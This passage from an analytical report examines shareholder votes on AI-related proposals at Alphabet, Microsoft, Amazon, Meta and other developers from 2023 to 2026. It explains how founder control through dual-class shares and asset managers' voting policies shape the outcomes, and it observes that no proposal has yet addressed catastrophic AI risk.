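In 2026 SHARE asked Alphabet, on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan and other investors, to rewrite the charter of its board's audit committee. The committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, its risks to human rights, and how Alphabet carries out its AI policies. It would also bring significant matters to the full board.

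The immediate grievance was that Alphabet had removed oversight of civil and human rights from the charter in October 2025, after including it since 2020. SHARE (2026) also pointed out that Google had earlier that year dropped a public commitment not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance that breached international norms, and that shareholders could not tell whether the board had known.

SHARE argues that weak oversight gets expensive. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly on technical infrastructure, so any failure would now affect a much bigger investment. Google agreed in 2026 to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant had recorded private conversations. Alphabet had also committed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance to settle a suit in which shareholders accused its directors of tolerating anticompetitive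 conduct. That suit was not about AI, but it shows that shareholders who sue over poor board oversight can obtain expensive commitments from a company.

The board answered that all its directors oversee AI with help from three committees, and that broad charters let those committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change. Alphabet (2026) added that its directors' expertise made "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary". SHARE replied that shared responsibility leaves no one accountable, and that Microsoft and Meta both name a committee in writing. According to SHARE, 63 percent of the hundred largest US listed companies assign AI oversight to a particular committee.

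SHARE has the stronger argument on accountability, because a written duty would be a small burden for Alphabet and would give shareholders a named group of directors to vote against. Alphabet has a decent case against assigning that duty to the audit committee, whose financial focus is not an obvious match for AI. The proposal won only 3.7 percent of the vote, and Glass Lewis thinks investors may have worried about overloading audit committees.

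This proposal could matter more for restraint than the requests for reports. If Alphabet has a policy on when to hold back a dangerous model, the committee would have had to oversee managers' compliance with it. The charter would not have specified what the committee should do if managers didn't comply.

### The standard objections

Boards most often reply that they already do what the filer wants. Microsoft called at least five of the six reports requested on its 2025 ballot unnecessary, and Alphabet said the same of the charter change and the assessment Vancity requested. Sometimes the reply is fair. Both main proxy advisers opposed Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft because they thought the company had disclosed enough. These companies publish a great deal, and Alphabet could point to technical reports on its models and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to provoke harmful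 output.

Boards have other objections for particular cases:

- The law will soon require it. Microsoft told the NLPC that European and Californian rules would oblige it to publish summaries of its training data.
- It would reveal secrets. According to Cave and colleagues, boards often warn that a report could expose the company's strategy.
- Someone else is responsible. Microsoft described OpenAI, its partner, as a separate organisation that manages its own data. The NLPC argued that Microsoft was now building its own models and could no longer use that excuse.

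In the voting papers for these four proposals, the boards did not argue that AI risk was an improper subject for shareholders. Apple and Disney did make a similar argument to the SEC in 2024, when they tried to keep the AFL-CIO's proposal off the ballot.

Even when a proposal fails every year, the board's replies can give the filer some new information. SHARE noted that Alphabet's statement against the proposal explained for the first time which committees deal with AI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had expanded its explanations each time shareholders refiled a proposal on data centres in countries with poor human rights records.

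### The missing proposal on catastrophic risk

No shareholder proposal at a listed AI developer appears to have addressed catastrophic risk, loss of control, safety frameworks or a pause. None of the 23 proposals that Cave and colleagues sorted concerns these subjects, and neither do any of the thirteen topics that Mishra lists for 2022 to mid-2025. Neither Microsoft's 2025 ballot nor Alphabet's 2026 ballot included such a proposal. Web searches for proposals on superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, loss of control, and existential or catastrophic risk also found none.

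Some AI proposals and related material use alarming language. Open MIC reproduced a headline about "existential risks", which referred to misinformation. Vancity's proposal at Alphabet quotes a reviewer who feared disinformation "on a catastrophic scale", and a US senator who told Google to shut a model down "until you can control it". The senator was complaining that the model had invented criminal allegations about her. The NLPC noted in 2025 that Microsoft had set up a team to develop superintelligence, then discussed privacy.

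These searches could have missed a proposal on catastrophic risk. The published lists cover only US companies, so they would omit a proposal at a listed Chinese developer, and they stop before Microsoft's December 2026 meeting. The searches might also miss a proposal that mentioned only a "pause" or a "safety framework". Some proposals never reach a ballot. Glass Lewis does not name the subjects of the seven that Amazon kept off its ballot in 2026, and Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) responds to a shareholder who said the company had excluded two. Still, a vote on catastrophic risk at a large American developer would have attracted attention, so it is unlikely that everyone missed one.

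Filing a proposal costs too little to explain the gap, and the rules can't explain it either, at least for proposals that request a report. A filer could take the wording that Arjuna and the NLPC both used and ask a developer to assess the risks to its finances and to public welfare from losing control of an advanced model, and to explain when it would delay such a model.

The filers' own priorities are a likelier explanation. They came to AI with long-standing concerns about labour, privacy, human rights or free speech, and none of them exists mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. Their financial arguments also depend on past lawsuits, fines and boycotts, and there is no settlement over a loss of control of AI to cite. A board would presumably answer such a proposal by saying that it already publishes safety reports and that managers should decide the timing of releases. But the proposal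 would at least put the subject to a vote, and no large investor has yet had to take a public position on it at an annual meeting.

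## How investors have voted on AI proposals, 2023 to 2026

Investors have voted more than thirty times on AI proposals at Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but apparently never on one about catastrophic risk at a large AI developer. All the proposals in the table below failed. Support ranged from 342 votes out of 12.5 billion at Alphabet in 2025 to 37.5 percent at Apple in 2024.

The percentages are votes in favour as a share of votes for and against, excluding abstentions. Many come from Form 8-K, which US companies use to report voting results to the SEC: Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025), Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025), and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). The 2026 figures for Alphabet use the vote counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filing, and those for Amazon come from Glass Lewis. For 2025, Microsoft's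 figures come from the company's own published results, and Apple's and Meta's come from PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc* and *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*. Earlier figures for these three companies come from Sustainable Investor, except Microsoft's for 2024, which comes from the National Legal and Policy Center's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025).

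| Company | Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Misinformation from generative AI | 21 | | | |
| Microsoft | Data used to train AI | | 36 | 13.4 | |
| Microsoft | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | | | 27.5 | |
| Microsoft | Checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | | | 26.3 | Due December 8 |
| Microsoft | AI tools for oil and gas companies | | | 8.8 | |
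| Microsoft | Censorship in generative AI | | | 0.7 | |
| Apple | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | | 37.5 | | |
| Apple | Data used to train AI | | | 11.6 | |
| Alphabet | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | | 18.6 | 14.3 | |
| Alphabet | Misinformation from generative AI | | 17.6 | | 9.3 |
| Alphabet | Audit committee's responsibility for AI | | 7.4 | | 3.7 |
| Alphabet | Data used to train AI | | | 12.4 | 12.3 |
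| Alphabet | Discrimination by generative AI | | | 0.5 | |
| Alphabet | AI apps preloaded on Android (floor proposal) | | | 0.000003 | |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centres | | | | 7.4 |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI | | | | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Customers' use of certain technologies, such as facial recognition | | 19.1 | | |
| Amazon | Board oversight of AI | | 9.7 | 10.3 | |
| Amazon | Climate goals and data centres | | | 20.1 | 18.4 |
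| Amazon | Data used to train AI | | | 10.8 | |
| Amazon | Workers' advisory council on AI (floor proposal) | | | | 0.001 |
| Meta | Misinformation from generative AI | | 17 | | |
| Meta | Data used to train AI | | | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Meta | Climate goals and data centres | | | | 6.9 |
| Meta | Data protection in AI chatbots | | | | 6.6 |

The table is incomplete, and a blank does not always mean that there was no vote. For example, shareholders had put the proposal on data centres to Microsoft before 2025. AI did drop off the ballot at Apple in 2026, when the only shareholder proposal was about the company's ties to China, according to Apple's *Form 8-K* (2026).

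### Why the averages exaggerate the fall

Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4 percent of the vote in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, the first year with ten or more of these proposals. Support has certainly fallen, but by less than these averages suggest.

In the table, the eight proposals at those three companies in 2025 average 9.8 percent support and the ten in 2026 average 7.6 percent, so they are very likely the ones Glass Lewis counted. Each year's set includes one floor proposal, which is a proposal a shareholder raises at the meeting that isn't in the company's voting papers. Nearly all investors vote in advance, so they had no real chance to support either one. Without the floor proposals, the averages are about 11 percent in 2025 and 8.5 percent in 2026.

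Glass Lewis's 2024 average of 21.4 percent is harder to explain. The six votes in the table for that year average about 15 percent, and none exceeded 19.1 percent. Including Meta's second AI proposal that year couldn't have raised the average that high, even with unanimous support from other shareholders, because Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, controlled about 61 percent of the votes. Glass Lewis says it includes proposals "indirectly" related to AI, so it may have counted some of the more popular ones on Amazon's ballot, such as a request for a report on warehouse working conditions that won 31 percent. For proposals that were clearly about AI, a better estimate is that average support fell from about 15 percent in 2024 to 11 percent and then 8.5 percent.

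Some of that decline also comes from where shareholders filed. Alphabet and Meta, where founders control most of the votes, accounted for four of the six proposals in 2024 and eight of the ten in 2026. The founders' effect is clearest in the 2026 proposal on climate goals and data centres, which shareholders filed in identical words at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, as Raimonde reported in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). It won 18.4 percent at Amazon but only about 7 percent at Alphabet and Meta. Without the founders' shares, support was an estimated 22 to 23 percent at both.

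The subjects of the proposals also changed. In 2024, three of the six proposals were about misinformation or AI-driven advertising, and each won at least 17 percent of the vote. By 2026, the ballots also included a proposal for a report on water use, which won 1.5 percent. Adding an unpopular proposal lowers average support even if no investor has changed its mind.

Some proposals are not in the averages because they never reached a vote. PRI lists a 2026 proposal on how Amazon deploys AI, but it was not among the four shareholder proposals that Amazon printed that year. A 2025 proposal on board oversight of AI and human rights won 10.3 percent at Amazon, so a vote on the 2026 proposal might have raised that year's average slightly.

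### The same proposal in different years

Following one proposal at one company avoids most of these problems. Support for that proposal fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, then changed very little.

The largest drop was at Microsoft, where support for the NLPC's proposal on training data fell from 36 percent in December 2024 to 13.4 percent a year later. If turnout was similar, support fell by more than a billion shares, so some of Microsoft's largest investors almost certainly changed their votes. The NLPC told the 2025 meeting that Microsoft had made only "minimal changes" to its AI reporting since the previous vote; if so, better disclosure is unlikely to explain the drop. Investors were also turning away from environmental and social proposals in general. At Alphabet, support for an assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights fell from 18.6 percent in 2024 to 14.3 percent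 in 2025.

From 2025 to 2026, support for the NLPC's proposal was almost unchanged at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta. Support for the climate proposal fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent at Amazon and from 8.2 to 7.4 percent at Alphabet, where the filers now tied it to electricity for data centres. Average support across these four proposals fell by about half a percentage point, compared with a 2.2-point drop in the Glass Lewis averages. The half-point drop is too small to show that investors were still losing interest in AI.

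Proposals on two other subjects returned to Alphabet's ballot after a gap of a year and won about half as much support as before. One of them, voted on in 2024 and 2026, asked to make the audit committee responsible for AI. Its support fell from 7.4 to 3.7 percent, although the 2026 text was close to the 2024 version in the PRI database. Alphabet had set up a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its board cited this in opposing the 2026 proposal. That may have satisfied some investors, although the new committee met only once in 2025.

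Support for the proposals on AI misinformation fell from 17.6 percent in 2024 to 9.3 percent in 2026, but the request had also changed. The 2024 filers asked for a yearly report, according to PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, while Vancity in 2026 asked for an outside assessor. Investors may have disliked the idea of an assessor, or they may have cared less about misinformation as generative AI became ordinary, but these two votes don't show which.

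### Requests for disclosure did best in 2024

In early 2024 a very general request could win a large vote. The AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple won 37.5 percent, though it didn't depend on any particular scandal. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) records 43 percent for the same proposal at Netflix, 24 percent at Warner Bros. Discovery and 2 percent at Paramount. Paramount's dual-class shares help to explain its low figure, but not the gap between Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery.

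The companies had said little about their use of AI at the time, so investors could support more disclosure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. As companies published more, the argument for further disclosure probably became less persuasive.

The filers saw more in these results. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) put support for the misinformation proposals at 56.3 percent of independent votes at Meta and 45.7 percent at Alphabet. Open MIC's advocacy director, Jessica Dheere, concluded that shareholders were "questioning the speed and scale" of the companies' commitment to generative AI. Some may have been, but they were voting only on whether to request a report. Most of Meta's outside shareholders wanted to know more about one of AI's harms, but they may not have accepted a later product launch.

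### Specific evidence did best in 2025

At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, two proposals about how governments might use the company's technology each won more than a quarter of the vote. The next most popular proposal won half as much.

One was the religious investors' proposal on Microsoft's checks for misuse. Its filers could cite a documented failure, the Israeli surveillance case, which Microsoft had partly admitted. ISS backed the proposal, support that the technology news site GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing. Glass Lewis opposed it. The evidence of misuse and the ISS recommendation both probably won votes, and the evidence may have influenced the recommendation.

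Support was lower at Meta, where a proposal on human rights due diligence won 4.2 percent in 2026. Corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that it would have won 13.6 percent without Zuckerberg's shares, which is still only about half the support for the Microsoft proposal. The comparison is rough because the companies' products and investors differ, but it suggests that a recent, confirmed case matters more than the general subject.

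The most popular proposal at that Microsoft meeting concerned the company's plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, and whether governments there could use its technology for surveillance or repression. The harm was only a possibility and the proposal did not need proof of past abuse, but the filer could name a country, a construction plan and a government with a known record.

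The Saudi vote suggests that a proposal on catastrophic risk may not need to cite a past catastrophe if its request is concrete enough. A shareholder might do better to ask how a developer handled a particular dangerous capability found in its own tests than to ask about the future of AI in general. We can only guess whether investors would be as concerned about a model's behaviour as they were about a government's, since none of these votes tested it.

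### Committees, councils and complaints about bias

Investors have given much less support to proposals that would change how a board is organised. In 2024, a proposal at Amazon for a new committee of independent directors to address AI's risks to human rights, with the power to meet employees and hire its own experts, won 9.7 percent of the vote. The next year's proposal, which PRI describes in *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, asked only for an outside assessment of whether the existing board and its committees could address those risks adequately. This milder request won only slightly more support, at 10.3 percent, so investors may have been satisfied with the board's oversight, or at least unwilling to challenge it.

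Glass Lewis similarly argues from the 2026 votes that investors hesitate to override a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. The 3.7 percent vote at Alphabet fits that view. Glass Lewis also cites the 0.001 percent vote for an AI advisory council at Amazon, but that vote is poor evidence for it.

MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026) reported that Joan Morris, a warehouse worker in Georgia, presented the Amazon proposal from the floor. She asked for a council made up mainly of hourly and frontline workers, and said that staff needed to know more about how the company was using AI and robots. United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution 2026* (2026) also argued on financial grounds that independent oversight would help Amazon manage the risks of automation. But Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement*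 (2026) lists only four shareholder proposals, and the council is not one of them, so investors who voted in advance could not choose how to vote on it. The proposal might still have lost badly if Amazon had printed it, but this result doesn't show whether it would have.

Proposals about political bias and censorship have won very little support even when they reached the ballot. In 2025, a proposal at Microsoft on censorship in generative AI won 0.7 percent of the vote, and one at Alphabet on discrimination by generative AI won 0.5 percent. The filers' politics can't fully explain this, since conservative groups filed both the most popular AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026 (the NLPC's, on training data) and the least popular (Inspire Investing's, on water).

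### IBM, Shopify and Palantir

Results at companies outside the five largest are similarly uneven. At IBM, which has no controlling founder, a proposal on AI bias won 2.4 percent of the vote in April 2026, according to UAO Research (2026). No AI proposal at Meta won more than 10.2 percent. The Meta vote of about 27 percent that UAO Research describes as the season's strongest for an AI proposal was on a proposal to hold annual votes on executive pay.

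At Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, SHARE went further than requesting a report and asked the company to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. Shareholders rejected the proposal in June 2026. The board had called it "a solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of sending the same AI policy to companies regardless of what they did. McLauchlan (2026), in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, reported that SHARE had expected to lose because Shopify's share structure gives its chief executive at least 40 percent of the votes. The defeat is therefore weak evidence of other shareholders' views, but investors elsewhere seem to share the board's objection.

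Investors sometimes made more progress through talks with companies than through votes. MÉDAC, a Quebec investor group, asked 14 Canadian companies to sign their government's voluntary code of conduct for AI. Shareholders rejected the request at nine, and MÉDAC withdrew it at some of the others after discussions with the companies.

The clearest contrast is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and depends on those contracts. In June 2026 its shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on how its products affect human rights. PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* puts support at 12.5 percent. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026), who filed the proposal, put it at 56 percent by their own calculation, which excludes insiders' votes. If that is roughly right, most outside investors wanted the report.

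Microsoft's vote on December 8, 2026 will show whether that kind of support lasts. In June the company published a summary of its second review of the Israeli military's use of its services, which some investors may regard as an adequate response. The filers disagree. They complain in a statement from Investor Advocates for Social Justice that the summary does not explain the review's methods or say whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. Under the current resubmission rule, a second vote below 15 percent would allow Microsoft to keep the subject off its ballot for a few years.

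## Who controls the votes at AI developers

Outside shareholders could in principle pass the proposal that Microsoft will put to a vote on December 8. At Alphabet and Meta, they could back a proposal unanimously and still lose, because the founders hold most of the votes. Two other AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, and their founders also kept control.

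### Ten votes for one share

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares (GOOGL) carry one vote each, Class C shares (GOOG) carry none, and Class B shares, which do not trade on any exchange, carry ten. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, Class B made up 6.9 percent of the company's shares and 58.9 percent of its votes in April 2026. Larry Page had 27.4 percent of all votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 percent. BlackRock, the largest outside holder on record, had 2.5 percent.

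Meta has a similar structure, with one-vote and ten-vote shares. According to Glass Lewis, founders held 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet at the time of the 2026 meetings, although they owned less than 20 percent of either company's economic value.

The founders' control of Alphabet is also hard to dilute because the company pays its employees in Class C stock, which carries no votes. Class C now makes up 45 percent of Alphabet's shares, so an institution can own a large stake in the company and have no vote on how it handles AI.

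### Estimating independent support

Meta does not separate the two classes when it reports results, as PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* points out, and neither does Alphabet. Anyone who wants to know what the other shareholders thought has to estimate it:

independent support = S / (1 − F/T)

S is the reported share of votes in favour, F is the founders' share of all available votes, and T is turnout, the share of available votes that shareholders cast. Founders normally vote all their shares and other shareholders don't, so the founders' share of the votes cast is F/T, which is larger than F. Everyone else cast the remaining 1 − F/T.

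For example, a 2026 proposal at Alphabet on the data used to train AI won 12.3 percent of the votes. With turnout of 91.3 percent, the founders cast 52.9/91.3, or about 58 percent, of the votes. The other shareholders cast the remaining 42 percent, so the proposal's support equals about 29 percent of their votes. For Meta, Feedbagel's *Meta Shareholders Reject Investor Proposals as Zuckerberg Pushes AI Strategy* puts turnout at just over 92 percent. The last three rows of the table apply the formula in reverse to the support a proposal needs before its filer can resubmit it.

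| Percent | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of all votes (F) | 52.9 | 60.8 |
| Turnout (T) | 91.3 | 92 |
| Reported support for the training-data proposal (S) | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| Estimated independent support | 29 | 30 |
| Independent support needed to reach 5 percent | 12 | 15 |
| Independent support needed to reach 15 percent | 36 | 44 |
| Independent support needed to reach 25 percent | 59 | 74 |

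A proposal backed by 30 percent of independent votes could return to the ballot year after year at a company without a controlling founder, but at Alphabet and Meta it would not qualify to return after its second vote.

The formula assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposals. They very likely did, since Page, Brin and Mark Zuckerberg sit on the boards that opposed them, but if any of the three voted in favour or did not vote, true independent support was lower. The formula also leaves out abstentions, which were few.

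Turnout is a bigger problem. Alphabet's 91.3 percent includes about 580 million shares that brokers could vote only on the choice of auditor. Shareholders cast about 12.3 billion votes for or against the training-data proposal itself, or 86.9 percent of all possible votes. At that turnout, estimated independent support rises to about 31 percent, and a proposal needs about 38 percent of independent votes to reach the 15 percent threshold. Meta's 92 percent probably includes such broker votes too. Corpgov's figures, which exclude Zuckerberg's shares, imply turnout of roughly 88 percent. At that level, a Meta proposal needs nearly half of the independent votes to reach 15 percent.

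*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives a higher estimate for the training-data proposal, 37.6 percent rather than 29 percent. About two points of the difference come from using the votes actually cast. The other six or so come from removing every Class B share, not just Page's and Brin's, on the assumption that their holders all voted with the board. Other directors and executives own some of the remaining Class B shares, and it makes sense to leave those out of a count of independent votes. But about 8 percent of Class B belongs to people who are neither directors nor executives, and nobody outside Alphabet knows whether or how they voted.

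The choice of method can reverse a result. In the same analysis, most outside votes opposed Alphabet's executive pay, with only 40.7 percent in favour. Removing only the founders' votes instead raises support to about 52 percent, enough for pay to pass. With that method, support for the climate proposal at Alphabet falls from 22.6 percent to about 19.

### The campaign for equal votes

Shareholders regularly ask Alphabet and Meta to give every share one vote. In 2026 the proposal won 31.2 percent of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5 percent at Meta, more than twice the support for any AI proposal at either company. The Alphabet proposal would have allowed seven years for the change. The board replied that the existing structure gives it strategic flexibility.

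Most outside shareholders want equal votes. With the lower turnout figures, the formula gives outside support of about 79 percent at Alphabet and 86 percent at Meta. The filers of the Meta proposal claimed 84 percent for an earlier vote in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. But the proposal cannot pass unless the founders vote to end their own control.

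Meta's shareholders also voted on whether the company should publish vote results by share class, which would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. That proposal won 20.1 percent of the vote. Under the formula, this amounts to a majority of independent votes, about 59 percent even at the higher turnout, while Glass Lewis calls the support a near-majority. These estimates can distinguish 30 percent support from 80 percent, but they are not precise enough to show whether a close vote reached a majority.

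The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of US pension funds and other asset owners, has opposed shares with unequal votes since it was founded in 1985. It argues that they entrench managers and reduce a company's value over time. The evidence on value is mixed. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, and three years is too short to test CII's claim about the long run.

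A controlling founder could help or harm efforts at restraint. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year, and no shareholder vote could overrule him or remove the directors who agreed. He could also ignore every investor who asked for a delay. The views of three founders matter far more in shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet than those of all the pension funds and asset managers combined.

### Microsoft and Amazon

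No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon, so the reported results are close to what shareholders in general think. Votes at these two companies are therefore the best evidence of investors' opinion of AI proposals, and the ones that could most plausibly embarrass a board.

Proposals on training data won 13.4 percent at Microsoft and 10.8 percent at Amazon in 2025, well under half of the estimated 31 percent independent support at Alphabet in 2026, even though many of the same funds own all of these companies. The formula behind the Alphabet estimate did not create this gap, because the votes in favour there came to about 26 percent of all Class A shares, even counting those that nobody voted.

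Some investors probably trust a founder-controlled board less and want more disclosure from it. Others may feel freer to vote against managers when they know the vote cannot succeed. Either way, independent support at Alphabet and Meta poorly predicts how votes would go if the founders lost control. Even taken at face value, 31 percent support would not have passed the proposal.

### Which developers have public shareholders

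Institutional investors can vote only at companies whose shares they can buy, and until 2026 they could not buy shares of xAI, Anthropic or OpenAI on a stock exchange. The table shows the position of the leading American developers in early December 2026.

| Developer | Publicly traded | Who controls most shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody |
| Amazon | Yes | Nobody |
| Alphabet | Yes | Page and Brin, 52.9 percent |
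| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg, 60.8 percent |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk, about 82 percent |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Seven co-founders, at least 50.1 percent |
| OpenAI | No | A nonprofit has ultimate control |

OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially filed paperwork for a public listing but had not decided on the timing. It said the listing might be "a while" away because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). No listing appears to have followed. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and is still technically controlled by a nonprofit.

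### SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Each public share of SpaceX carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, and Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk would hold 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering. The National Law Review notes that nobody can remove him as chairman, chief executive or chief technical officer without his vote.

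All the other shareholders together would have 17.6 percent of the votes. If Musk opposed a proposal, it could not reach the 25 percent it would need after three votes in five years, even if every other shareholder supported it. To reach 15 percent, it would need at least 85 percent of their votes.

Few proposals are likely to get that far. SpaceX is a Texas company and planned to use the state's new limits on who may file them. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board, mentions only the 3 percent ownership threshold, while Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights* includes the statute's alternative of $1 million of stock. Many mid-sized funds could hold $1 million of stock, but 3 percent of just the shares sold in the offering cost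 $2.25 billion, and the company has many more shares.

Musk has more than 80 percent of the votes, so any filer would have to solicit him to meet the other Texas condition, which requires soliciting the holders of 67 percent of the votes.

In its letter, CII asked for a single class of shares, or at least for the extra votes to expire within seven years. It also objected to bylaws that force shareholders into arbitration and bar them from suing as a group. SpaceX published *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) two days after the letter.

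### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders raised about $119.5 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers in the public offering received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares.

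Lichtenberg describes two ways the founders could lose this control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share has no set expiry date, but it disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that owns it.

Anthropic's founders cannot choose the whole board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they appoint their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the listing documents, argues that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

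Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest outside owners, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, but they hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. An investor therefore gains little by pressing Amazon to use its stake. Investors who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering cannot file a proposal there under Rule 14a-8 before November 2027, because the rule requires at least a year's ownership, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

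Under these terms, a decision to hold back is better protected than at any other listed developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors could defend a costly delay on public safety grounds more easily than Alphabet's could. Shareholders who objected could sell their shares but could not vote the directors out.

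Anthropic may not use this freedom. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. It would have to keep paying those bills during a pause, so suppliers' contracts could make a long pause expensive even if the suppliers cast no votes. Some of these suppliers, including Google and Broadcom, are also shareholders. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts to pressure the company.

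## How asset managers and proxy advisers decide their votes

The three biggest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have opposed nearly every AI proposal on record. Their votes matter most at companies without a controlling founder, such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. BlackRock and Vanguard say they leave strategy to a company's board, which could include a decision to delay a model.

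### One AI proposal at Vanguard

In February 2025, Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal about the data used to train AI. Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* explains how the firm, one of Apple's largest shareholders, decided its vote.

Many investors start with a proxy adviser's report. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), written for the research firm Morningstar, collects the reasons managers published for their votes on AI proposals. Two European managers, Allianz Global Investors and Candriam, justified their support for the Apple proposal in identical sentences, so they probably took the wording from the same adviser.

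Vanguard's policy required its stewardship team to judge each proposal case by case. In practice, the team asked whether the topic mattered financially to the company, whether the request was too prescriptive, and whether it would fill a gap in what the company did or disclosed.

The team then spoke to Apple's managers and an independent director, and read what Apple had published. When Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, it disclosed much more than before, including principles for responsible AI and information about its training data. The team decided this was enough, and the funds voted against the proposal. Investors who had chosen a different policy through Vanguard's client voting programme had their part of the shares voted under that policy. The proposal won 11.6 percent of the vote.

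Aviva, a British manager, voted in favour, citing a lawsuit over eavesdropping by Apple's assistant, Siri, and copyright cases against Apple's partner OpenAI. Aviva thought these cases were a reason to want Apple to publish more, whereas Vanguard had asked whether Apple was already publishing enough. Vanguard doesn't mention any conversation with the filer in its account. Aberdeen, another British manager, had spoken to both Apple and the filer before supporting a different AI proposal in 2024.

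### What the written policies say

*Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists no new rule on AI at either manager. Both apply general tests. BlackRock, for example, considers whether a proposal addresses a material risk to the company's long-term financial performance, and it opposes proposals it thinks would micromanage the company.

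When BlackRock and Vanguard do discuss AI, they mention its opportunities at least as much as its dangers. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) describes companies trying to turn investment in new technology into returns. Vanguard reports that boards were monitoring AI as an emerging risk, recruiting directors who understood it, and overseeing how its adoption could benefit shareholders.

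BlackRock's written guidelines have also become more deferential to boards. In *BlackRock Investment Stewardship's Updated Guidelines*, Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues highlight a new statement that BlackRock generally supports boards' voting recommendations. According to Alliance Advisors, BlackRock removed a passage about supporting a proposal or opposing directors when a company was too slow to address a material risk. BlackRock can still do either if it thinks a board is failing to protect shareholders' long-term financial interests.

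Both managers split their stewardship teams in two before the 2026 season. Vanguard said this would diversify the voices in shareholder voting, but Cooley found that the two Vanguard teams' US policies were identical except for the funds they covered.

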